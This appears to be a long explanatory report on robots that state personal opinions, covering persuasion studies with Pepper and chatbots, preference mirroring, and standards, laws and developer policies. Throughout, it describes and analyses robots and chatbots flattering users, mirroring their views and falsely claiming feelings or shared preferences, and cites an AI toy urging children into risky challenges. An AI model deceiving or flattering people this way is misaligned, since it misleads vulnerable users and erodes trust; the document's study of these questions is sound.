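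Chatbots can change political behaviour too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on signing petitions and donating, in experiments that included one with 9,950 people. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with facts work less well for political action. A robot trying to get a patient to exercise may therefore need a different style from one trying to change the patient's opinion.

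### Adding a voice and a face

A speaking robot cannot easily deliver messages as long as those of the highly persuasive text chatbots. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word message would take about two minutes to say, and the listener could not skim or reread it. In the pilot, Pepper kept its arguments short unless people asked for more, so it is closer to the AI limited to short messages, which was only as persuasive as a good debater. Pepper can still answer faster than a person types, however, and the chatbot experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

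Robots also mishear people. In the pilot, Pepper's software made errors in 39% of the remarks it processed, though people often did not notice because the reply still fitted. They minded the delay of about three seconds before each response more than the errors. The researchers have since built a version that responds in less than a second and lets people interrupt, so the delay was probably temporary.

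A direct test would have the same language model argue the same case through a robot, a voice and text, and compare how many people each one persuaded. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several have tested part of the question.

| Study | What it compared | Result | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) | Persuasive and ordinary conversations, in text and in audio | The AI persuaded people in both | Only 24 people used audio, and they also saw a transcript |
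| *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) | A voice alone and a voice with a virtual human | Average trust of 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human | It measured trust rather than persuasion, and the body was on a screen |

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, also cited in the pilot study, robots that ran on a language model engaged people better than voice or text agents did. But people can enjoy talking to a robot and still ignore its advice.

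Older research, mostly with robots that did not use language models, gives mixed results. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of how robots adapt to their users, cites one experiment in which people trusted a robot no more than its virtual counterpart and another in which they trusted a robot no more than a smart speaker. It also cites a study in which students with a personalised robot tutor learned more than students who had the same kind of tutor as a voice or on a screen. Learning from a tutor is closer to being persuaded than rating a robot's trustworthiness is, but students usually want to learn, whereas a patient may not want to do the exercise a robot is recommending.

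Research on people gives little reason to expect that a face makes a message much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening on a video call did not make persuasion more effective. These findings may not apply to robots, however, because a robot is in the same room as its listener.

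A robot's body might matter more over time. In the experiment that compared a robot with its virtual counterpart, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. A robot in the living room can also restart the conversation every morning, while a text chatbot's user can close the window. The pilot with Pepper lasted about an hour, so it is unknown whether people would come to accept more of a robot's opinions or stop listening to them.

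## What do standards, laws and developers' rules say about robots that voice opinions?

Most standards and laws that apply to talking robots do not mention opinions. A statement such as "I also prefer exercising alone" falls only under broader rules against deception, unnecessary human likeness or manipulation. The robot ethics standards are voluntary. The European Union and some American states have binding rules, but these mainly ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Someone who knows this can still believe that the machine shares their preference. The few rules that deal with opinions directly come from China, the US federal government and the companies that develop language models, and they concern politics and other contested subjects more than personal preferences.

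### The fourth principle of robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils held a meeting at which technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists drew up five principles for people who design, sell or use robots. The group published them online in 2011, and they became known as the EPSRC principles, after the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them with only minor corrections.

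The fourth principle is the most relevant to robot opinions. Under its semi-legal version, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. The version for the general public omits transparency and prohibits only using the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users. Neither version bans all deception. A robot that mirrors a healthy adult's preferences to get them to do a few more wrist turns is not exploiting a vulnerable user, so it probably complies as long as it does not hide that it is a robot.

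Boden and colleagues worried that if people became attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs that cost money. They accept that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, and think this is sometimes desirable. But they want anyone who meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggest a visible bar code or a public register of what each robot does. A register entry could expose preference mirroring if it stated that the robot agrees with every answer, and not only that it is a robot.

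The group found this principle the hardest of the five to put into words. It meant all five to inform debate, not as strict laws. They have influenced practice mainly through a British standard that incorporates them.

### BS 8611 and its replacement

BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body, published its guide to the ethical design of robots in April 2016. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) calls it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The guide lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups (societal, commercial and financial, environmental, and those tied to the robot's application), with advice on reducing each. It is guidance, not a code of practice, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

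Under the 2016 edition, which Winkle and colleagues quote, designers should avoid "unnecessary anthropomorphization", or making a machine more human-like than its job requires. They should also avoid deceiving people through the robot's behaviour or appearance. Human-like features are acceptable only for "well-defined, limited and socially-accepted purposes", so a robot coach could be acceptable if its social manner helps people exercise.

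The 2016 edition did not define deception or explain why it is wrong, so it left open whether falsely claiming to share a preference counts as deception. Winkle and colleagues had to define it themselves as the intentional use of social cues that imply human-level social or emotional abilities, particularly cues that suggest the robot is emotionally invested in the user. "I'm pleased to meet you" fits that description better than "I also chose outdoors", which misrepresents the robot's history more than its concern for the user.

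BSI's *BS 8611:2016* (2016) lists the 2016 edition as withdrawn on 27 March 2023, though people still quote its wording. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the new edition updated Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks, and otherwise made only editorial changes. A contents list in SAI Global's *BS 8611:2016* (2016) shows that Clause 5 of the old edition contained the ethical guidelines and Clause 7 covered verification and validation. The revision may therefore have changed the advice on deception and human-like design, but BSI's public summary mentions neither.

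In *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the page on which it invited comments, BSI explained that it was revising the standard because new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical hazards. It also cautioned that the standard's remedies may not be sufficient in every situation.

One part of the old edition suits robots that run on language models surprisingly well. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, a trade-press summary, identical robots that learn may come to behave differently and pose different risks, so designers and operators should be able to identify the changes in each robot. For example, a care home with two such robots would need to know if one had begun to agree with residents more than the other.

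### Assessing the ethical risks of a robot coach

BS 8611 recommends that designers assess ethical risks by extending the usual safety procedure to psychological, social and environmental harm. Assessors list the hazards, judge how likely and how serious the harm from each is, and choose a remedy for each. The standard defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of harm, and ethical risk as the probability of that harm given how often and how severely the hazard affects people.

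Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the procedure on an imaginary teddy bear with cameras in its eyes and a chatbot for conversation. They rate the risk that a child will believe the bear has feelings for her as medium, and propose stopping the bear from saying things such as "I like you" or "why are you sad?". The bear also lets parents watch and listen from another room. Winfield and Winkle suggest removing this function because they see a great risk that parents will rely on it.

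Winfield and Winkle's remedies can conflict. To keep a child from playing obsessively, they suggest having the bear announce that it needs to sleep. Unless its battery is low, this is a false claim about the bear's inner state, and their remedy for deception is supposed to prevent such claims.

Winkle and colleagues applied the method to a robot coach that behaves as Pepper did in the wrist-turn experiment. They covered only the risks linked to its social behaviour.

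| Hazard | What could go wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The patient believes the robot has feelings that depend on whether they exercise | Use less emotional language and be open that it is a robot |
| Over-trusting | The patient, carer or therapist overestimates how well the robot can judge exercise | Refer to the humans in charge, explain the robot's limits and do not suggest that it can give feedback it cannot |
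| Dislike | The patient finds the robot's human-like manner unpleasant | Cut unnecessary social behaviour |

They then rewrote Pepper's lines to follow these remedies and showed 121 people three videos in which it coached an actor. In the higher-risk version, Pepper spoke much as it had in the wrist-turn experiment. In the lower-risk version, it mentioned that people had built and programmed it, referred to other people's difficulties with exercise, and suggested that the patient's therapist would be impressed instead of claiming to be pleased itself. The third version left out the social talk.

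On five-point scales, people rated the higher-risk robot 4.02 for likeability, the lower-risk one 3.87 and the plain one 3.31. The lower-risk robot's more honest script therefore kept about four-fifths of the higher-risk robot's gain over the plain one, and about the same share of the gain in how caring the robot seemed (calculated from the published means). People thought the two social robots were about equally trustworthy and expert. They would also have given the lower-risk robot slightly less responsibility for monitoring the patient, as a remedy for over-trust should ensure.

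Still, 67 people found the higher-risk robot the most motivating, compared with 41 for the lower-risk one. Winkle and colleagues use results like these to argue that the standard is too strict for assistive robots. The study shows that people can like a franker coach almost as much as a less frank one. It doesn't show whether they would work as hard for it, because nobody in the study did any exercise, and in the wrist-turn experiment people's ratings of Pepper did not predict how much they did.

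An ethical risk assessment also depends heavily on who carries it out. Winfield and Winkle call it subjective and note that psychologists have no agreed measure for hazards such as over-trusting. They recommend testing the robot with a wide range of users and repeating the assessment throughout the robot's life. A 2022 follow-up, *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, applies the method to a real toy called Purrble.

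Other researchers have tried to make the first step more systematic. *EHAZOP* (2024) describes a trial in which participants applied guide words such as "more" and "opposite" to the functions of Ari, an assistive robot, to imagine how each could go wrong. Using "more" for Ari's social function, they identified seven hazards, three of which they thought they would probably have missed otherwise. Applied to preference mirroring, "more" might suggest a coach that agrees too much, for instance with a patient who says it is better not to exercise at all.

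### Standards on simulated empathy and nudging

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, covers the development, use and retirement of machines that imitate aspects of human empathy in its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024). The standard would apply to a robot that notices somebody is tired and responds sympathetically, but not necessarily to one that gives its opinion of a cake, since a robot can do that without imitating empathy.

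In February 2026, IEEE approved its *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), an extension for AI companions and assistants. It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as a partner to people. Because this description depends on the software and the marketing, not on whether the product has a body, a companion robot that runs on a language model could fall within it, but a robot that follows a fixed script probably would not.

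Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the document's 29 recommendations. Developers should be honest that the product is a machine, be open about its limits, and avoid manipulation, sycophancy and tricks that keep people engaged. The recommendation against sycophancy is the closest any of these standards comes to addressing preference mirroring. The standard is voluntary, like the other IEEE documents. The lab is enthusiastic about it, but the lab's own Andrew McStay chaired the working group. The association also published a white paper, *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, which considers a range of positions instead of assuming that all deception by an AI partner is wrong.

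A standard on nudging would be more relevant to a robot coach. IEEE approved the project in June 2017, but its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* was still a draft in August 2026. An earlier description, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions, a definition that covers almost any recommendation from a robot.

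The newer description is narrower, covering systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means", and it requires organisations to produce evidence that they have taken steps to prevent harm. Preference mirroring fits the description well because the robot's claim changes with each listener. A robot that tells everybody it likes walking might not be adaptive enough to count.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

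Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide interactive AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed penalties under its rules for high-risk AI, but that the transparency duties are in effect. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million, according to *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026).

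The transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act clearly cover robots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets as examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission expects regulators to apply it.

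A company need not tell people they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, and visible mechanical parts make it more obvious. The European Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly, and rules it out for systems open to the public if users include older people or others to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with AI. It also gives the example of a lifelike robotic pet, whose owner may not realise that AI is involved. A robot coach in a care home should therefore tell residents that it is an AI system, even if, like Pepper, it would not be mistaken for a person.

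One clear notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as those involving older users, health advice or companions that people may become attached to. A care-home robot could fit all of these. The robot must also identify itself when somebody asks what it is or seems confused about it.

The duty applies only to AI, and the Commission does not count simple rule-based replies as AI. The duty might therefore not cover a commercial robot that repeated a stored "I also chose" after each answer, depending on the rest of its software, but it would cover a robot that generated the same false claim with a language model.

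Even when Article 50's disclosure duty applies, a robot could say "I am an AI system" and still claim to prefer exercising alone. But the Commission stresses that a system that meets Article 50 may violate other parts of the Act.

The most relevant of these is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended this, because the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is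 at least reasonably likely. Breaching either ban carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's separate guidelines on these bans, adopted in July 2025, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and stop smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, even if users find quitting unpleasant, so the ban does not apply. By the same reasoning, a robot that feigns agreement to get a healthy patient to exercise is almost certainly legal under Article 5. The bans can apply to machines with bodies, as in the guidelines' example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for praise and digital rewards.

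EU consumer law fills some of the gap when a robot sells something. It prohibits traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission also notes that traders may have to disclose, before a customer signs up, that a service such as virtual coaching relies on AI, even if the use of AI is obvious. But a robot's taste in exercise is not a characteristic of the gym subscription it sells, so a customer who signed up because the robot seemed like-minded would have to argue on other grounds that the pretence was an unfair sales practice.

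### American states and China

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems, with or without a screen, that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so a companion robot is unlikely to qualify.

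California law requires operators to tell users that they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human. An adult talking to Pepper would not think so, so the law would not require a notice. Operators have additional duties towards users they know to be children, including reminding them at least every three hours during continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts.

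New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to notify users that the machine is not human, even when that is obvious. They must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the conversation continues, but they need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The law applies to systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a conversation about personal matters. A robot that remembers a resident's family and asks how she is feeling could qualify, while one that only counts squats would not. Neither state's law makes it illegal for a robot to claim a preference.

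Lawmakers have also focused on children. Emotional AI Lab reports that New York has moved to bar companion bots for minors and that legislators across the United States introduced dozens of chatbot bills in the first weeks of 2026. One, by the Californian senator Steve Padilla, proposed a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots. Such a ban would remove the need to decide what a toy may say about itself, but it would also ban harmless toys.

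China's rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered emotional interaction through text, images, sound, video and other means, which is broad enough to include a talking robot. It prohibited emotional manipulation and required companies to remind users that they were dealing with AI. It also banned services that simulate older users' relatives, which would rule out some dementia carers' suggestion that a robot use a relative's face or voice.

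China also regulates the content of opinions. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values" and does not undermine state power. A children's robot that stays silent about Tiananmen may therefore be following the law. The rule gives makers a strong reason to restrict a robot's political opinions, but no reason to stop it from pretending to share a child's tastes, such as a favourite colour.

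### Rules that come with the language model

Companies that develop language models write rules for how the models should handle opinions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Under the 2025 editions, a model should by default take an objective point of view on contested subjects and describe the main positions fairly. It must not steer people towards an agenda of its own, and it should avoid flattery and lies, including white lies.

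Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. On contested questions, the constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people with deeply different views. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked directly, it may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. A robot waiter running on Claude could therefore tell a diner plainly that fish is healthy, but should not volunteer an opinion on whether voting should be compulsory.

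The honesty rules matter more when a robot falsely claims to share a person's preference. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind. Role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying, and companies may give Claude a persona with another name and personality. But a robot's maker would have a weak argument for treating "I also prefer exercising alone" as part of such a persona if the listener does not know the robot is playing a part. Under the constitution, Claude should also not influence people in ways it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

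A robot inherits these rules only as tendencies that the model's developer has trained into the model. The robot's maker can change some of them through its own instructions, or choose a model from a developer with different rules. The model may also fail to follow the rules, as the research on sycophancy shows. Because they are company policies, a care-home resident who hears a white lie from the robot cannot enforce them as a regulator can enforce the AI Act.

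A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, which is itself a contested political judgement.

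These conditions could apply to a robot in a federal veterans' hospital if the government buys the language model that runs it, but they do not bind a private care home. They also do not cover matters of taste, such as a preference for exercising alone, which nobody would regard as partisan.

### One sentence in a care home

Suppose a German care home buys a robot that uses a language model to coach residents. An 82-year-old woman tells the robot she would rather exercise alone than join the morning class, and it replies, "I also prefer exercising alone." The table shows how the rules would apply.

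| Rule | Binding? | Effect on the robot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth EPSRC principle | No | Objectionable if it exploits her, and she should be able to find out what the robot is |
| BS 8611 | No | A possible case of deception and unnecessary human likeness, at least under the 2016 edition |
| IEEE practice for AI companions | No | Discouraged if it is deceptive or sycophantic, provided the maker markets the robot as a companion or assistant |
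| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Allowed, but the robot must have told her that it is AI |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Banned only if it manipulates or exploits her and significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | No, company policy | Conflicts with the rules on honesty, unless it counts as role-play |
| US federal procurement rules | Only through federal contracts | None, even in a federal hospital, because the preference is not ideological |

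If the home were in New York and the robot remembered her and asked about her feelings, state law would also require a notice but would still allow the reply. If the robot then sold her private coaching she could not afford, its reply would become part of a sales practice that might break consumer law. The practice could also fall under Article 5 if the robot exploited her age and the financial harm was significant.

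The reply could also harm her without leading to a sale. If the class is the only time she meets other residents, a robot that endorses skipping it may leave her lonelier. Telling her that the robot is a machine would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the endorsement. An ethical risk assessment could identify the problem beforehand. The assessors might then have the robot acknowledge her preference without claiming to share it, and mention who else will be at the class.

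A regulator would also find it much easier to check for a missing notice than for a false preference. An inspector can switch the robot on and hear whether it gives the notice, but would have to compare what it said to several residents to discover that it agrees with everybody. Winfield and Winkle recommend building a secure data recorder into robots for accident investigations, but they would keep only the last few hours of data to protect privacy. That record might be enough to explain why a robot gave one resident bad advice, but it would not show that the robot had told another resident a week earlier that it preferred exercising in company.

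## Should robots be designed to state personal stances?

Some people think robots should never state opinions, because the opinions are not really theirs. Others think stating opinions makes robots better at conversation, motivation and care. One compromise is to allow opinions on matters of taste but not on contested subjects. Another is to let each user decide. Users often like a robot that talks about itself, but there is little evidence that such a robot helps them more over weeks or months. They like a robot almost as much when it is open about its programming.

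### The case for leaving opinions out

When a friend recommends exercising outdoors, the advice is useful because the friend has tried it. A robot has not, so its claim to prefer the outdoors gives the listener no information about exercise. Listeners who realise this would lose nothing if the robot didn't state a preference, but others, probably including many young children and people with dementia, may give the opinion weight it does not deserve.

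Leaving opinions out may also do little harm if people mainly want a machine to pay attention to them. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* describes what researchers learned from using a stress-management chatbot themselves for four weeks. They grew frustrated that the moods and reflections they recorded seemed to disappear into the system. They rarely wished for a more empathic chatbot, but they wanted signs that it was listening, such as a reference to an earlier conversation. A robot coach can give such a sign without stating an opinion, for example by saying "You chose outdoors". However, a few researchers testing a chatbot on themselves provide only weak evidence about patients.

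A complete ban would also rule out harmless and useful sentences. "I think you should rest that wrist" doesn't claim any taste or experience, and "I think" shows the patient that the advice could be wrong. Without those words, the robot would sound more certain than it should. A ban also wouldn't stop a robot from influencing people through its choice of facts, as Pepper did when it mentioned only the benefits of fish. The argument is much stronger against claims to have chosen, tasted or enjoyed something, which a robot can drop without becoming less clear.

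### The case for a robot with a character

Some older people say they want a robot with opinions. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes four workshops in Sweden with 28 people aged 66 to 86. Participants expected a companion robot to have a personality and views of its own. One man said conversation is interesting because you find out what the other person thinks, and a woman imagined asking the robot for its opinion when friends disagreed over a game. Irfan and colleagues recommend giving the robot a character whose preferences, opinions and memories develop over time.

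The participants had only watched a researcher talk to a Furhat robot for two minutes, so they were describing a robot they imagined. Most of them lived with a partner, and they generally doubted that a robot could make people less lonely. They may also have wanted different things from "opinions". Someone who asks a robot to settle an argument about a game's rules wants its knowledge, which it can provide without pretending to have tastes.

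Experiments with characters on a screen give some support to first-person speech. In *Engagement vs. Deceit* (Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, 2009), a virtual exercise counsellor told users stories that it presented either as its own or as those of people it knew. According to a summary in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016), users enjoyed the first-person stories more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor when it told stories that way. They did not find it significantly more dishonest.

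Nasihati Gilani and colleagues had 60 people swap stories with two characters, one of whom talked about himself and the other about an acquaintance. People said they shared more personal information with the character who talked about himself (3.92 against 3.65 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly more rapport with him (3.61 against 3.42, p = 0.08), but only when the characters claimed to be human. When the characters said they were computer-generated, it made little difference whose story they told. The benefit of speaking in the first person may therefore depend on the character pretending to be human. But each character always told the same kind of story, so people may have preferred one character or his stories.

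Honesty did not seem to matter in another experiment, in which a Nao robot coached people through exercises. The robot presented itself either as a robot or as a traveller from another planet, and people's ratings and activity did not differ between the two.

People who enjoy talking to a coach do not necessarily exercise more. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes two studies of emotional virtual coaches that lasted more than 28 days, one on physical activity and one on eating fruit. Users preferred the emotional coaches, but the coaches did not change their behaviour. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change* reports a similar result for an exercise coach that tried to build a relationship with its users. It also describes a coach that told stories and repeated itself less, which kept people more engaged but had a negative effect on their behaviour.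 The two reviews may cover some of the same trials, since both draw on Bickmore's work. A robot in the room might do better than a character on a screen, but the best evidence that a robot's social talk increases exercise is the wrist-turn experiment, which lasted one session.

### Three versions of a robot coach

In the video study by Winkle and colleagues, 121 people watched three videos of Pepper coaching an actor, in varying order. In one, Pepper did not engage in social talk. In another, it referred to its programming and to other people's difficulties with exercise, and in the third it claimed to have feelings. The camera showed only the back of the actor's head, so that viewers could not judge the robot by the actor's expression.

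| Mean rating out of 5 | Control | Refers to its programming and to other people | Claims feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

People rated the robot that claimed feelings significantly higher for goodwill and likeability than the one with the more open script, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations. They differed more when they had to pick one robot. Of 120 people, 67 found the robot that claimed feelings the most motivating and about a third chose the more open one, but only about half (60 of 121) said they would prefer to work with the one that claimed feelings.

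Some people preferred the robot that claimed feelings because they liked its human, caring manner. Others preferred the more open robot, which they called honest and genuine. Some people found one of the social robots the most motivating but would still rather have worked with the control.

Winkle and colleagues object that following BS 8611's advice against unnecessary human likeness would make a robot coach better for some users and worse for others. Few of their participants objected to any deception, so the researchers think the greater risk is that some people will dislike the robot's manner and refuse to use it. They therefore propose making the human likeness of the robot's behaviour adjustable, with options similar to the three scripts.

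The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the standard already allows human-like features for some purposes, and Winkle and colleagues believe coaching is one of them. They add that the user, rather than the designer, should decide how much human likeness is necessary.

The video study did not measure behaviour. Its more open script also differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which difference kept the robot likeable. The videos may also have hidden the ethical problem of deception. The great majority of viewers said that none of the three robots was deceptive, whereas many people who had met Pepper called it deceptive but acceptable. Winkle and colleagues suggest that people dismiss deception more easily when it happens to someone else, and recommend assessing it with people who meet the robot.

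### A robot that never disagrees

People can learn more from a robot with a steady view than from one that agrees with everybody. Suppose physiotherapists find that patients who exercise in the morning are more likely to keep it up, so they have a robot coach recommend mornings to everyone. A patient who already prefers mornings learns something when this robot agrees with her. A robot that agrees with everyone would have endorsed any time she chose, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right. A patient with a bad idea, such as exercising through sharp pain, needs a robot that can disagree.

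Disagreement does not have to end a conversation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a chatbot that Stanford University entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. The chatbot exchanged opinions with users on popular subjects such as animals and films, and the researchers tested three approaches. In the first, it always agreed. In the second, it asked for the user's reason and then explained why it disagreed. In the third, it disagreed at first but gave in once the user gave a reason. With each approach, the chatbot then asked whether the user wanted to keep sharing opinions.

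People wanted to continue chatting in 58.7% of cases both when the chatbot always agreed and when it listened and then disagreed. When it gave in, the figure was 52.7%, with a margin of about 3.5 points. People may have found it insincere for the chatbot to abandon a view so quickly. However, the test was mild, because after any disagreement the chatbot always agreed with the person about the next subject. The robot Pepper, by contrast, lost people's trust when it disagreed with them. The results may differ because continuing a chat requires less trust than handing over personal data.

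The main objection to a steady view is that it can influence people more than mirroring does. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people found an assistant more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that did not. Part of this difference may be statistical. People with strong opinions tend to give slightly more moderate answers the second time, regardless of what happens in between, which moves them closer to an assistant that disagrees with them and further from one that agrees. This tendency cannot explain the whole result, because opinions moved towards the assistant's side by about 0.2 points on average across all participants.

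A steady view also gives whoever writes it influence over every user at once. If a company's robots tell 10,000 patients that exercising alone is better, they may persuade thousands to leave a class that was good for them. Mirroring would mostly confirm what each patient already wanted. People cannot be relied on to resist a robot's bad advice. In *Sense and Sensibility*, 25 of the 40 students gave up a correct answer for the robot's wrong one at least once. A robot that disagreed with the person had much less influence in the picture task by Pusceddu and colleagues, but there a second robot agreed with the person. A steady view is therefore better than mirroring only if someone has checked it and will take responsibility for it.

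### Taste, politics and neutrality

One compromise is to let robots have steady views on subjects like pizza, where persuading someone does little harm, but not on politics. The Stanford researchers did this with their chatbot. They collected 900,000 Twitter posts in which people gave a reason for liking or disliking something, then approved by hand 1,012 reasons on 109 uncontroversial subjects.

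Political opinions affect other people as well, and a company could have the same opinion repeated in thousands of homes by changing one instruction. GeekWire reports University of Washington research in which politically biased chatbots nudged both Democrats and Republicans towards opposing viewpoints. Withholding such opinions may also make a machine more credible. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more users trust language models instructed to take a more neutral stance.

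But it is hard to say which opinions are only matters of taste. "I love steak" is a matter of taste to most diners but morally provocative to some vegetarians. Even a seemingly harmless preference, such as exercising alone, could do more damage to a lonely care-home resident than a robot's opinion about compulsory voting. Designers who sort opinions only by subject will miss cases like this, so they also need to consider who is listening and what that person might do.

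Neutrality may also be impossible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a moderate view is still a political position, and that staying out of a dispute tends to favour the stronger side. Even a fact can imply a stance. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the machine replies that schools currently get 30%, the person may take this as an endorsement of that figure. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ideas flourish.

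Fisher and colleagues therefore look for ways to approximate neutrality. The table shows how a robot could use five of them when a user says that voting should be compulsory and asks for the robot's opinion.

| Approach | What the robot might say | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I don't discuss politics." | It frustrates people and can deny them useful information |
| Avoid the question | "Voting is compulsory in Australia." | The fact may sound like an endorsement |
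| Give several views | "Supporters say more people would take part. Opponents say people should be free to stay at home." | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer can get long |
| Disclose a leaning | "I think it should be, but my answers tend to lean that way." | The opinion can influence even people who know about the leaning |
| Reflect the user's view | "I agree with you." | It reinforces whatever the user already believes |

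The last approach is preference mirroring applied to politics. Fisher and colleagues count it as a form of neutrality because it treats each user's view alike, although it tells each of two people who disagree that they are right. Neutrality alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject mirroring.

A robot can still aim for neutrality even though perfect neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality is a matter of degree. Giving the main arguments on both sides is closer to neutral than backing one side. It is also practical, since OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several views on 99% of the political questions in their tests (though GPT-4o also classified the responses). A robot that speaks its answers would have to keep them short, perhaps by giving one argument for each side and offering to give more.

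### Letting users choose

People want different things from a robot, so a single rule about stating opinions would suit some and annoy others. This is the best argument for letting users decide. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025), some university students with disabilities wanted a study companion that would cheer them on, while others wanted one that was "brutally honest". Preferences also depend on the robot's job. *One Size Does not Fit All* (2023) found that preferences for a human-like look or voice differed between six roles.

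However, users may choose the settings that sway them most. The robot that claimed feelings was the most popular in the videos, but Winkle and colleagues considered it the riskiest. People in the experiment by Eder and colleagues were more satisfied with an assistant that shared their opinion, so many would probably choose one that always agreed with them. Lonely people might be especially likely to choose a setting that makes the robot claim to care about them, and to be hurt by it later.

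A choice also means little if users do not know what they are choosing. A patient offered "friendly" and "plain" on a menu cannot tell from those labels that the friendly robot agrees with everybody. The consent conversation that Babel and colleagues propose could cover this, but they also identify a harder case, which they call the "Santa Claus AI" problem. An educational robot may help a child partly because the child believes it is a person. The child holds this false belief even if a parent chose the setting, and somebody must decide when and how to correct it.

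Designers could avoid much of this difficulty by letting users choose only how much a robot chats, how warm it sounds and how bluntly it criticises them, while keeping everything it says about itself true on every setting. The students who wanted encouragement and those who wanted blunt honesty could then each get what they wanted. People who liked Pepper because it seemed to have feelings would lose something, but the ratings from the videos suggest the average loss would be small.

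### Five versions of one sentence

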